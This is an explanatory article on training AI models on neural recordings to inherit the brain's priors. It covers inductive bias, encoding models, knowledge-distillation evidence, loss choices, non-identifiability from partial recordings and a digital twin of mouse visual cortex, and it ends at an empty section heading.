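# Training AI models on large-scale neural recordings to inherit the brain's priors

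## Brain recordings as training data: the idea and its background

Training on neural recordings is a line of research between neuroscience and machine learning. Researchers record brain activity while an animal or a person looks at pictures, watches films or listens to speech, and then fit an artificial neural network to the recordings. Some want a better model of the brain, while others want to improve AI and hope that the fitted network will take on whatever allows brains to cope with situations they have never met. The approach is an alternative to an older plan, whole brain emulation, which relies on the brain's wiring diagram. Its value for AI depends on whether a network fitted to brain activity comes to generalize as a brain does or only gets good at predicting brain activity, which is not yet known.

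### Inductive bias

Suppose someone trains two networks to tell apples from pears, and every apple in the training set happens to be red and every pear green. (The fruit come from *Awareness of current inductive bias research related to human-like decisions*, a post on the Alignment Forum.) One network learns to sort by colour and the other by shape, and both get every training picture right. When they are then shown a green apple, the colour network labels it a pear, while the shape network labels it an apple. The training data can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both networks.

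An inductive bias, or prior, is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalizations over others that fit its training data equally well. Sinz, Pitkow and colleagues (2019), in *Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence*, treat it as the joint effect of everything that defines a learning algorithm, including its architecture and learning rule. Engineers build in such biases on purpose. For example, a convolutional network, long the standard design for images, applies the same small filters at every position, so once it learns a pattern in one corner, it can detect that pattern elsewhere in the picture without further examples.

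A learner needs some bias to generalize beyond its training data. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* illustrates this with the extreme case of a learner that memorizes every input with its answer, which fits the training set perfectly but cannot handle a new input. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* draws a trade-off from the No Free Lunch theorem, Wolpert and Macready's result implying that no single algorithm learns efficiently on all problems. Stronger priors make learning easier where their assumptions hold, but those assumptions hold for fewer problems.

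### Why brains might have good ones

Brains evolved in the world we want machines to handle, so they are an obvious place to look for useful priors. The usual argument starts with how much data models need. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* cites estimates that the 2023 language model GPT-4 consumed dozens of terabytes of text, many orders of magnitude more than a toddler needs to learn to speak. The column attributes the gap to inheritance: animals start life with solutions found by evolution and passed on in compressed form through the genome. The comparison is rough, because a toddler also takes in years of sight, sound and touch, but the gap is still large.

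Newborn animals give more direct evidence. Wang, Vasas and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain*, exposed newly hatched chicks to an artificial companion of one colour and then tested how they responded to neighbouring colours. The chicks' responses fell off unevenly, whereas an unbiased learner's should fall off equally in both directions as the colour moves away. The chicks also sometimes preferred a colour they had never seen, and they learned faster with colours that are rare in nature. A Bayesian model fitted the results when it included initial preferences that experience then updated. This is good evidence for a prior in the strict sense, present before any reward or teaching, though a prior about colours that suits a chick may not suit anything else.

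Inherited structure can help a network perform better from the start, learn faster, or both. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, networks that started from a compressed artificial "genome" initially performed better than networks with random starting values, but then learned at the same rate. Brains may well have both advantages, and an adult brain also has a lifetime of learning, so a recording of its activity mixes all three.

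According to *Neural rhythms as priors of speech computations* (2026), the precise forms of the priors that development establishes in the brain are not well understood, so engineers cannot simply program them into a model. Training on brain recordings is appealing because it could copy these priors without requiring researchers to understand them first.

### Wiring or activity

One of the two things to copy from is the connectome, the complete diagram of which neurons connect to which. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe how researchers obtain it in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Researchers chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image each section under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. Complete connectomes exist for a small worm and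 for the fruit fly. In the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses (the contacts between neurons). Storing images of a whole mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take about an exabyte (a million terabytes).

Cost aside, a wiring diagram made by electron microscopy reveals little about which transmitter a neuron releases or which receptors and ion channels it has. These properties determine how strong a connection is and how readily a neuron fires. Nobody can yet infer what a circuit does from its structure alone.

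Recording activity has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It works on a living brain and captures what neurons do when a given picture appears, but it reaches only some of them. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution; the closest attempt covers about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain. Recordings also miss most chemical signalling. Passive recordings often do not determine a model's parameters, so differently built models can fit the same activity.

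Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of a system's behaviour, from simulation, which need only reproduce the behaviour. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the person's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably make one up. A network fitted only to neural activity is also a simulation by this definition. Neural recordings hold far more information than a diary, but the network could still go wrong on cases they leave out, which is where a prior matters most.

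In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) give a practical reason to fit models to neural activity. Neuroscientists don't know the brain's structure in enough detail to transfer its ability to generalize by rebuilding its parts. It may be better to copy the brain's representations, meaning the patterns of response that images evoke, without copying the structure that produces them.

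### What a recording contains

A neural recording measures brain activity over time, and different methods produce very different data. In two-photon calcium imaging, neurons carry a fluorescent indicator that brightens as calcium rises in an active cell, and researchers scan the tissue with a laser microscope. *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019) used this method to record from awake mice that could run on a treadmill while natural images appeared for half a second each. Each sample paired an image with about 8,000 numbers, one per recorded neuron in primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process visual input. Calcium imaging can now record about a million neurons in mouse cortex, around one percent of the mouse brain. However, large recordings often take only 1 to 30 readings a second, which is too slow to detect individual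 spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which neurons signal, in many types of neuron.

Electrodes record spikes with millisecond precision but from fewer cells, typically hundreds to a few thousand with the best current probes. Safarani and colleagues used an older 32-channel electrode in two macaque monkeys. Each image appeared for 120 milliseconds, and each sample paired the image with every recorded neuron's spike count between 40 and 160 milliseconds after onset. They collected 458 V1 neurons over 32 sessions, or about 14 per session. Human recordings of this kind depend on patients who have electrodes implanted for medical reasons. MIT CSAIL's *Using Deep Learning to Uncover the Brain* describes one such collection, the Brain Treebank, which covers ten people watching 26 films over about 43 hours. It includes 223,000 spoken words that researchers can match to the moment the person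 heard them.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no surgery and covers the whole brain. It tracks blood oxygen, which changes some seconds after neurons become active, and a scanner typically takes a new image every second or two. Each image records a value for every voxel, a small block of tissue, and a training sample pairs these values with what the person was seeing or hearing a few seconds earlier. Each voxel averages over tens of thousands of neurons, as Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) note in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. A wide variety of models can account for fMRI data equally well, so the data cannot be used to tell which of them has the brain's prior.

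All of these signals are noisy. The same picture shown twice to the same animal evokes different responses, partly because the animal's movement, pupil size and attention change. Li and colleagues therefore showed 100 of their 5,100 images ten times each and gave unreliable neurons less weight. They weighted each neuron by σ/η, where σ² is the variance of its average response across images and η² is the average variance across repeats of the same image. Even so, their measurements of how similar the responses to two images were, when taken from single showings, correlated at only 0.39 with values averaged over repeats. To reduce noise in fMRI, Mineault and colleagues recommend scanning each person for at least tens of hours, and ideally hundreds.

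### The encoding model

The basic tool for working with neural recordings is the encoding model, which predicts neural responses from the stimulus. In the standard design, a core, usually a convolutional network, turns an image x into a list of features f(x). Each neuron n has its own readout, a set of weights wₙ, and its predicted response is the weighted sum wₙ · f(x), often passed through a simple function that keeps it positive. Many models also take in the animal's running speed and the position and size of its pupil, so that the core does not have to use the image to account for responses caused by the animal's state.

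Researchers train the core and readouts together. They show the model an image, compare its predictions r̂ with the measured responses r, and adjust all the weights to reduce the error. The error can be the squared difference or, for spike counts, the Poisson loss r̂ − r log r̂, which accounts for the greater variability of larger counts.

All neurons share the core, but each has its own readout. Any prior that the network inherits from the brain would have to be mainly in the core. Mineault and colleagues show with simulations that a wrong core limits accuracy, however much data is recorded. For example, a V1 neuron may respond to an edge even when the edge shifts a little. A readout that can only weight the brightness of individual pixels will never fully predict that neuron's response, because the right combination of pixels changes with every shift. Learning a good core takes much more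 data than fitting a readout, but researchers can pool the data across sessions and animals.

A trained encoding model also filters out noise. In Li and colleagues' experiment, image similarities computed from the model's predictions correlated at 0.73 with the averaged measurements, compared with 0.39 for single showings. Safarani and colleagues also used their model to predict V1 responses to all 100,000 training images in an image-classification dataset, although the monkeys had seen only about 24,000 images. In both studies, the network therefore learned from a model's predictions of brain responses, including their errors, rather than directly from the recordings.

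### Three uses of the recordings

The encoding model can be the goal in itself. A model accurate enough for scientists to run experiments on it in place of the animal is called a digital twin, and researchers have built one for mouse visual cortex. Digital twins have helped show how visual neurons change their tuning with the state of the brain, and which changes to an image leave a given neuron's response the same.

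A different aim is to improve a network that has a job to do, such as classifying images or transcribing speech. The recordings then act as a constraint on its training. In neural regularization the network minimizes

L = L_task + α · L_similarity,

where L_task measures its mistakes on the job, L_similarity grows as its internal representations depart from the recorded ones, and α sets how much the brain data count. Co-training gives the network two jobs at once, the task and the prediction of neural responses, with a common core. Brain-tuning takes a speech or language model that has already had its ordinary training and trains it further to predict human brain activity.

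The remaining use is to pretrain a brain foundation model on recordings pooled from many animals or people, usually without labels, and then adapt it to a new individual. BrainBERT, an early example from the same MIT work as the Brain Treebank, learns to represent short stretches of brain activity and group them by similarity.

These uses call for different evidence. Comparing a classifier constrained by brain data with an unconstrained one on unfamiliar pictures gives direct evidence of whether a useful bias was transferred. High accuracy in a digital twin or a brain foundation model mainly shows that the model can predict neural activity.

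### Where the proposal came from

Scattered experiments came before any general statement of the idea. Gwern Branwen (2018), in *WBE and DRL*, listed several and argued that people had overlooked the approaches between learning everything from scratch and scanning a whole brain. Branwen credited the observation to a Reddit commenter, starspawn0. The suggestion was to train networks to imitate brain activity. Researchers would show the same images to many people, train a starting network to match one person's recordings, adjust the starting network, and repeat with the next person. The aim is to learn the general algorithm that every brain carries out in its own way, rather than to copy a particular brain. Branwen thought that such a system might reach human-level AI long before emulation did, and that people concerned with AI risk should therefore pay attention, but also suspected that a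 simpler method with more data would work better for most tasks. A later proposal, *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, moves back towards emulation by training a separate network to reconstruct the recordings from each brain region.

The main reference in the research literature is a 2019 paper by Fabian Sinz, Xaq Pitkow, Jacob Reimer, Matthias Bethge and Andreas Tolias. They argued that artificial networks have rather nonspecific biases and so often rely on patterns that hold only in the training data, while brains generalize across drastic changes in sensory input. Charrington's summary, in the interview *Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence with Andreas Tolias*, is that neuroscience could supply better biases by constraining both a network's representations and its architecture. Safarani and colleagues credit the paper with the "neural co-training hypothesis", which holds that a network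 will generalize better if it learns a task and neural responses together. They report that the hypothesis had not been tested before their own experiment. All five also worked on the 2019 mouse experiment by Li and colleagues.

Tolias and Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research also co-wrote *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a fifteen-author roadmap that ties the proposal to AI safety. Mineault and colleagues start from the fact that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that people mostly stay robust in unfamiliar conditions, understand what others mean and can cooperate. Current networks are less robust. An imperceptible change to a photograph of a chihuahua can make a standard classifier confidently label it a microwave. Such a change does not fool people, so the fault lies in a mismatch between the network's features and ours, and brain recordings are one way to measure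 ours. Mineault and colleagues also hope brain data will help with specification, which means getting a system to do what people mean, so that a robot asked for the apples does not bring everything red.

The roadmap itself raises the obvious objection that humans wage war, favour their own group and are easy to manipulate. It proposes copying only the desirable traits, but this is difficult with recordings because they do not come with those traits separated from the rest.

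Cost is a harder problem, because behaviour is cheap to collect. Mineault and colleagues cite estimates that speech conveys about 39 bits a second and many other kinds of overt behaviour at most about 10. Brain decoders have reached about 13 bits a second for speech with implanted electrodes, and about 7 for text with fMRI. Recordings are therefore worth collecting only if they provide more information per dollar than behaviour, or information that behaviour cannot provide. In 2024 Mineault and colleagues had not yet seen a clear demonstration of fine-tuning on brain data that was directly relevant to safety.

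*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) proposes training large models on brain recordings alongside ordinary data. Today's large models learn mainly from text, labels and ratings, which are all products of observable behaviour. Donoso hypothesises that the part of brain activity scanners capture includes information that never shows up in behaviour, and that models could learn from it. Because scans are scarce, Donoso would use them for a few valuable steps of training, such as those that now rely on human ratings or written examples of reasoning. The paper is theoretical, and its author works at a neurotechnology company. The hypothesis is plausible enough, but what scanners capture beyond behaviour also includes daydreams, discomfort and noise, so the approach depends heavily on picking the right signals.

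## Why matching brain responses might or might not pass on a prior

Even if researchers record the right signals, a network that matches them may not acquire the brain's prior. Whether it does depends largely on what "inheriting a prior" means. People use the phrase for at least three different results, and a network could achieve one without the others.

### What a network could inherit

Reproducing the brain's responses is the least demanding goal. Researchers test this by holding back some stimuli during training and checking how well the network predicts the brain activity those stimuli evoked. If the held-back pictures resemble the training pictures, a high score shows little more than a good fit. A harder test uses a new kind of stimulus, such as drawings for a network trained on photographs.

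A network might also generalize on a task as the brain does, for example by recognizing a green apple after training only on red ones. Researchers can check this by comparing networks trained with and without the recordings on an out-of-distribution test, which uses inputs of a kind absent from training. They should also train a shuffled control, a network that gets the same training but with neural responses assigned to the wrong stimuli, because a gain could come from having any extra target. Better accuracy than both comparison networks would show that the recordings supplied a useful bias. Showing that it is the brain's bias would also require the network to share the animal's quirks. For example, a network with a newly hatched chick's prior about colour should have the chick's lopsided preferences, whether or not they improve accuracy.

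The most ambitious goal is for the network to learn new tasks from as few examples as a brain needs. Researchers can test this by training the network on an unfamiliar task, counting the examples it needs to reach a given accuracy, and comparing that count with those for the animal and a control network. This test comes closest to measuring a prior in the strict sense. A trained network's answers reflect both its bias and its data, so the clearest way to see the bias is to watch the network learn.

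Measuring a bias is hard even in small artificial circuits. *Meta-Learning the Inductive Biases of Simple Neural Circuits* (2022) proposes an indirect method in which one network labels a set of inputs and the circuit under study trains on some of them. The labelling network then adjusts its labels to reduce the circuit's errors on the rest. The final labels show which patterns the circuit generalizes easily. The method uses gradient descent through the learner, so researchers could apply it to a network fitted to recordings but not directly to the animal.

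### What a recording from an adult leaves out

A recording from an adult mixes inherited structure with learning, so a network fitted to it may pick up either. *Inductive biases, pretraining and fine-tuning jointly account for brain responses to speech* (2021) compared networks with fMRI responses to speech. Networks trained on Dutch, or on English, which is phonetically related to it, matched the responses best overall, and architecture also affected the match. If a network fitted to such recordings then did well on Dutch, the score alone wouldn't show whether it had learned a general bias for speech or just some Dutch.

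The recording also doesn't show the brain's learning rule, meaning how its connections change in response to experience. Two animals with different learning rules could end up with the same adult responses, and a network fitted to either animal would be the same. That network would still learn by gradient descent. Matching adult responses could speed up its later learning by giving it good features to start from, but would not pass on the brain's way of learning.

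For some purposes, it does not matter that recordings mix evolved priors with learned ones. Whatever an animal has learned by adulthood biases what it learns next, and an engineer who wants a camera to cope with fog may not care whether the right features came from evolution or experience. But a network can get experience more easily from ordinary data than from recordings. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) notes that networks already resemble brains substantially, and suggests that this may be because both face similar tasks and data. Some of what a recording contains may therefore be what a network would have learned anyway, so resemblance to a brain is not by itself evidence that the network gained anything from the recordings.

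### The argument for transfer

Matching brain responses might pass on a prior because recordings add constraints that the labels don't provide. The labels for the red apples and green pears fit sorting by colour and sorting by shape equally well. But if some neurons respond to shape regardless of colour, a network with only colour features can't reproduce their activity, even though it gets every label right. Researchers can also record responses to pictures outside the task, such as red balls and green bottles. These responses constrain the network on images the labels don't cover.

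Mineault and colleagues argue that a student network that has to match a teacher's inner activity must follow the teacher's strategy as well as reproduce its answers. They tested this with an artificial teacher that resists adversarial perturbations, and the student became more robust.

However, brains represent colour as well as shape, so a network that matches the recordings faithfully will have both features, and its final layer can still sort the fruit by colour. Matching guarantees only that a feature is available, not that the network will rely on it. Any preference would have to come from how strongly the matched representation expresses each feature, or from recordings made while the animal performs the task.

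### Distillation between artificial networks

In knowledge distillation, engineers train a student network to copy the probabilities that a teacher network outputs. For a handwritten 7, the teacher might give 90 percent to "7" and 8 percent to "1". Unlike a plain label, the smaller probabilities carry information about how the teacher generalizes. Distillation is the closest thing to a trial run for training a model on brain data, and researchers can check the result because they know the teacher completely.

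In *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation*, Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020) trained convolutional networks and plain, fully connected networks on ordinary handwritten digits, then tested them on digits that were shifted or resized. Convolutional networks handle such changes well because of their built-in bias. Abnar and colleagues then used a convolutional network to teach a plain one, again with ordinary digits only. As a control, they used one plain network to teach another. They averaged accuracies over four runs.

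| Network | Ordinary digits | Resized | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, trained alone | 98.5% | 79.4% | 37.3% |
| Plain, taught by a plain network | 98.5% | 83.9% | 39.5% |
| Plain, taught by a convolutional network | 98.8% | 90.4% | 51.0% |
| Convolutional, trained alone | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% |

The student therefore picked up some of the teacher's bias from outputs for digits that had been neither shifted nor resized. Its internal representations also came to resemble the teacher's, although it was trained only on the teacher's outputs. But it closed only about two thirds of the gap on resized digits and less than a quarter of it on shifted ones. The difference would have been easy to miss on ordinary digits, where all four rows look alike.

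A further experiment by the same group suggests that a student's architecture limits what it can learn from a teacher. The teacher was an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and compresses everything it has read into a single memory. It scored 97.7 percent on choosing the right verb form in sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are". With the LSTM as teacher, a standard Transformer, which reads all the words at once, improved from 95.4 to 96.0 percent. A Transformer restricted to reading in order improved from 96.4 to 97.2, and one that also applied the same operation repeatedly, as an LSTM does, improved from 96.9 to 97.5. Students that had more in common with the teacher closed a larger share of the gap between their original score and the teacher's. This is discouraging for brain data, since a brain has less in common with any of these networks than they have with each other.

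The plain teacher used as a control helped much less. This is evidence against the view that soft probabilities help any student by making it less overconfident, regardless of what the teacher has learned. *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (2023) also argues against this view, citing evidence that distillation can make a student more confident, whereas label smoothing alone should make it less confident.

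Students can also inherit a teacher's weaknesses, and their accuracy may not reveal it. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) tested students that were about as accurate as a network trained alone (69.2 to 70.1 percent, against 70.0). Adversarial images made to fool the teacher fooled these students more often than they fooled the independent network.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, are more pessimistic about how closely a student copies its teacher. They distinguish generalization (how well the student does on new data) from fidelity (how often it gives the same answer as its teacher). In one experiment, teacher and student had the same architecture, so a perfect copy was possible, but the two agreed on only about 77 percent of test images. Giving the student the teacher's starting weights made no difference.

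The student may have disagreed with the teacher partly because the training images did not distinguish good copies from bad ones, but using more images and more varied ones raised agreement only slightly. The larger problem was that the student failed to match the teacher even on the images it trained on, where agreement was 79 percent after 300 passes through the data and 83 percent after 5,000. When Stanton and colleagues started the student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights, it reached nearly 100 percent agreement with 37.5 percent of the teacher in the blend, but got stuck on a poor solution with 25 percent or less. This method can't be used when the teacher is a brain, because nobody can start a network partway to a brain's weights.

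In another experiment, students taught by a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as the students trained to copy it did. Good networks agree a lot simply because they are often right. Studies with brain data likewise need to check whether training on an animal's recordings brings a network closer to that animal than training on another useful target would.

The two groups' results are compatible. Abnar and colleagues found that students take on some of a teacher's tendencies, while Stanton and colleagues found that students match the teacher poorly on individual pictures. We should expect transfer from a brain to be modest and uneven too. Brain recordings have the advantage of including internal activity, which ordinary distillation leaves out, but they are noisy and cover few of the neurons.

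Using an encoding model as the teacher avoids the noise in neural recordings and lets researchers predict responses to any number of new images, but it also adds its own bias. If the encoding model's core is a convolutional network, a student may learn from it some of what the plain network learned from its convolutional teacher, which doesn't come from the brain. An encoding model of the same design fitted to shuffled responses would help separate this bias from what the student learns from the brain data.

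### Why the choice of loss matters

The training loss can define "matching the brain" in different ways. In co-training, a linear readout of the network has to predict each neuron's response. In similarity matching, which Li and colleagues used with recordings from mice, the network's responses to two images have to be as similar to each other as the recorded neurons' responses are. A small example shows how much these requirements can differ.

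Take two images, A and B, and two recorded neurons. All values are already centred, meaning that each is a difference from the unit's average over a larger set of images. The neurons respond to A with (1, 1) and to B with (1, −1). The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, the sum of the products divided by the lengths of the two vectors:

(1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / (√2 × √2) = 0.

In the brain's responses, then, the images are unrelated. Now suppose that a network represents A as (10, 1) and B as (10, −1). Its cosine is

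(10 × 10 + 1 × (−1)) / (√101 × √101) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98,

so in the network they are almost the same. Yet a linear readout predicts both neurons perfectly. It multiplies the network's first unit by 0.1 and leaves the second as it is. The prediction error is zero, and training has no reason to change the core. A similarity loss would be large.

The difference affects later learning. Suppose someone adds a new output to the network, with all its weights at zero, and takes one step of gradient descent to raise that output for A. The weights move in the direction of A's vector, so the output for B rises 98 percent as much as the output for A. With the brain's representation, the output for B would not rise at all. Both representations predict the neurons equally well, but they lead to different generalizations from the same example, which means they embody different priors.

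Similarity matching is also limited, because it fixes how images relate to each other but not how any single unit responds. A network that represented A as (√2, 0) and B as (0, √2) would also have a cosine of 0, but each of its units would respond to only one image, while each recorded neuron responds to both.

Readouts are more constrained in practice than in the example. Researchers fit them to limited, noisy data and usually penalize large weights, so features that the network represents only weakly are hard to use. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) describes how prediction error depends on both the size of the dataset and the geometry of the representation. Training a network to predict responses therefore constrains its geometry somewhat, but less than a loss that targets geometry directly.

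In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) compared the two kinds of measure when the right answer was known. They used artificial networks in place of the brain, recorded 3,000 units from each layer, and tested which of six candidate architectures matched best. One candidate always had the same architecture as the target, and the recordings had no noise. Scores from linear readouts usually ranked the right architecture first, but for several layers they ranked another higher. For one such layer, the scores would have led a researcher to conclude that a purely feedforward network had recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the circuit. Centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure, ranked the right architecture first in every network they tested, though some wrong ones scored nearly as high.

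Han and colleagues found that very different architectures got almost the same readout scores on real macaque recordings from the visual areas beyond V1. A high score there is therefore little evidence of which architecture, with its particular biases, resembles the brain's.

### Different mechanisms can fit the same recording

A stricter loss can't make up for unrecorded neurons. When different mechanisms would produce the same recorded activity, the mechanism is non-identifiable from that recording, and a network that fits the recording perfectly may work differently from the brain. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily this happens.

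They simulated two circuits that keep a running total of their input, as a brain might when it weighs evidence. One is a line attractor, in which a pattern of activity excites itself just enough to persist. The other is a feedforward chain, which has no self-sustaining pattern and retains a signal by passing it from stage to stage. For each circuit, they fitted a standard model with five hidden variables to the activity of 5 percent of the neurons.

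Both fits were excellent, and both fitted models were line attractors. A pattern's duration in such a model depends on its eigenvalue λ, the fraction of itself that the pattern feeds back. If a single neuron's activity fades with time constant τ, the pattern fades with time constant τ / |1 − λ| (for complex eigenvalues, λ is the real part). At λ = 0 the pattern lasts as long as a single neuron's activity, and at λ = 0.99 it lasts a hundred times as long. All the chain's eigenvalues are 0, but in the model fitted to it, the longest-lasting pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the second-longest-lasting one.

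A small model has no room for a long chain, so it can only produce a long memory by feeding activity back to itself. Qian and colleagues worked this out exactly for a simple chain driven by noise. As the chain grows and the number of recorded neurons stays fixed, the best-fitting model keeps the true connections between the recorded neurons and adds one false connection, through which the neuron that receives its signal from the unrecorded part of the chain excites itself. This loop replaces all the missing neurons.

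The loop does no harm within the range of the recording, but the two circuits behave differently outside it. A chain loses a signal once it has passed the last stage, whereas in the fitted model the signal fades gradually. A chain also tolerates small errors in the strength of its connections, which ruin a line attractor's memory. Someone who hoped to inherit the brain's way of remembering would instead get a mechanism that fails differently, and couldn't tell this from the quality of the fit. But a good fit can also come from the right mechanism. When the real circuit was a line attractor, the model recovered it well from the same 5 percent.

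In further simulations with nonlinear circuits, Qian and colleagues tried four fitting methods, and all produced false structure. Adding hidden units to the student to represent the unrecorded neurons did not fix this. Recording more neurons should help, and *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) similarly calculates that the reconstructed dynamics can differ widely from the true ones when the sample of neurons is extremely sparse.

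Non-identifiability matters for the transfer of priors because recordings only narrow down the possible mechanisms. The student's own inductive bias, which the brain data were supposed to replace, determines which of the mechanisms that fit is learned. In these simulations, that bias was the fitted model's preference for a small number of variables. A network with a different mechanism can still generalize as the brain does over the range that matters to an engineer, but the recordings alone can't guarantee this.

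More informative experiments could narrow the choice further. Qian and colleagues point to perturbation, in which researchers push the activity of chosen neurons and watch how the circuit recovers. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives conditions under which data with such interventions determine a circuit's hidden state up to an affine map, which is a linear transformation plus a shift. That would help, but the axes of the hidden state could still be stretched relative to one another, like those of the network that confused A and B. Recovering the right hidden states also doesn't guarantee recovering the right mechanism. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) fitted models to the current and voltage of a single simulated neuron, and found that recovering the neuron's hidden variables did not establish that a model had recovered the rules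 by which they change.

Wiring data can help as well, so the connectome might be used alongside recordings and not only as an alternative to them. In simulations, *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* found that recording a small number of neurons is enough to infer the activity of unrecorded ones well above chance if the connectome is known, but that the inference fails without it.

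Recording every neuron would not be enough on its own, either. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) used a simulated larval zebrafish that sees moving stripes and swims after them. The researchers had the activity of all 36 units in the modelled circuit and knew every connection. A language model wrote and refined programs to predict that activity. The best programs clearly beat established forecasting methods on the three patterns of motion used in training but failed on a fourth. They had relied on statistical shortcuts, and their internal connections did not match those of the circuit. When the search also received information about which connections exist, the resulting model worked on the fourth pattern and closely recovered the sign and strength of the connections.

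The same simulation shows that the wrong model can even get a better prediction score than the right one. When Lueckmann and colleagues ran the true circuit without its visual input, it predicted worse than a naive rule that activity would stay at its recent average. The true circuit settles to rest without input, while the recorded activity had continued because the fish was still watching stripes. They advise people who model real recordings to supply the stimulus, constrain the model with wiring data, and test it on kinds of stimuli that were not in its training data.

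## Predicting responses to new stimuli: digital twins of mouse visual cortex

If a network fitted to neural recordings can also predict how the brain responds to kinds of stimulus it never trained on, it has learned something more general than the recordings. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) tested this with a digital twin of mouse visual cortex in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. Four of them had also co-written *Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence*. The twin is trained only to predict neural activity, so it shows how far a network can generalize when it learns from brain activity alone.

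### The recordings

Wang and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 awake mice. Each mouse could walk on a treadmill while its head was held still. It watched a monitor with its left eye while a two-photon microscope scanned its right visual cortex between six and seven times a second. A camera filmed the eye to track the pupil's position and size.

A single session cannot supply much data because the animal's attention wanes and the equipment drifts, so the researchers pooled sessions from eight of the mice. This gave them more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons responding to natural videos. The neurons were in V1 and five of the higher visual areas around it. The researchers kept the other mice for testing.

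### How the model works

The model has four modules, trained together. The perspective module estimates what the mouse sees. When a mouse looks up, a given point on its retina receives a different part of the video frame than when it looks down. A small network converts pupil position into three angles of eye rotation. The module then traces rays from a simulated retina to the monitor and assigns each point on the retina the brightness it would receive.

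The modulation module tracks the mouse's state. It is a small LSTM that combines running speed and pupil size, a rough sign of alertness, with its memory of the preceding moments.

The core does most of the model's computation, in two stages. The first stage applies convolutional filters that extend over time as well as over the image, so a filter can respond to an edge moving right and ignore the same edge moving left. These filters use only current and past frames. The second stage is recurrent. It combines the visual features with the animal's state and carries information forward from one moment to the next. The core outputs 512 features for every position in the visual field.

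The readout gives each neuron n a position pₙ in the visual field, a list of 512 weights wₙ and a constant bₙ. The predicted response at time t is

rₙ(t) = exp(wₙ · h(pₙ, t) + bₙ),

where h(pₙ, t) is the core's list of features at the neuron's position. In effect, the position describes where in the scene the neuron is sensitive and the weights describe what it is sensitive to.

Some of the model's biases, such as having each neuron read from one small spot, come from this design and not from the mice. Wang and colleagues also tried a core with attention, the mechanism used in Transformers. It performed about as well as the convolutional core when trained on all the data, but worse when trained on only four minutes of video. They suggest that the convolutional core may have the better inductive bias for this problem, or that they had not tuned the attention version thoroughly enough.

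Wang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the model one at a time to see which mattered. Accuracy fell by 2.3 percent without the perspective module, by 2.8 percent without the modulation module, and by 0.88 percent with filters that did not extend over time. It fell by 9.6 percent when they trained with squared error instead of the Poisson loss, a larger drop than from any of the changes to the architecture. Even so, they attribute most of the model's improvement over earlier models to the larger dataset.

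Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Author Correction* that the model is an ensemble of four networks. Each has its own modulation module, core and readout weights, and the final prediction is the average of their predictions. The correction leaves the results and conclusions unchanged. However, averaging several networks often improves accuracy by itself, so it may account for some of the gain over older models.

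### Measuring accuracy when neurons are noisy

Because neural responses are noisy, even a perfect model could not predict them exactly. Wang and colleagues showed the test videos several times, averaged the responses, and calculated the correlation between this average and the model's prediction. They then divided the result by the highest correlation that a perfect model could be expected to reach:

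CC_norm = CC_abs / CC_max.

The ceiling CC_max depends on how much of the neuron's activity repeats from one showing to the next. Let y be the neuron's response to a single showing, ȳ its average over N showings, and Var the variance over the course of the video. Then

CC_max = √[(N · Var(ȳ) − mean Var(y)) / ((N − 1) · Var(ȳ))].

The formula is easier to follow if y is the sum of a signal with variance S, which repeats, and independent noise with variance σ², which does not. Averaging N showings divides the noise variance by N, and the formula reduces to

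CC_max = √[S / (S + σ²/N)].

Suppose the noise variance is four times the signal variance and the mouse sees the video ten times. The ceiling is then √(1/1.4), or about 0.85. A model whose predictions correlate at 0.55 with the averaged responses would have a CC_norm of 0.55/0.85, or about 0.65.

Scores around 0.65 are typical of this work. The share of variance that a prediction explains is the square of the correlation, so a model with this score accounts for about 42 percent of the repeatable part of the neuron's response and misses the other 58 percent.

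The twin nevertheless improved on the best earlier model of this kind, published by Sinz and colleagues in 2018. When Wang and colleagues trained their architecture on the same V1 recordings from three mice, it was 25 to 46 percent more accurate. In new recordings, it predicted responses in higher visual areas about as well as in V1, although neurons in the higher areas respond to more complex features.

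### New mice and new kinds of stimulus

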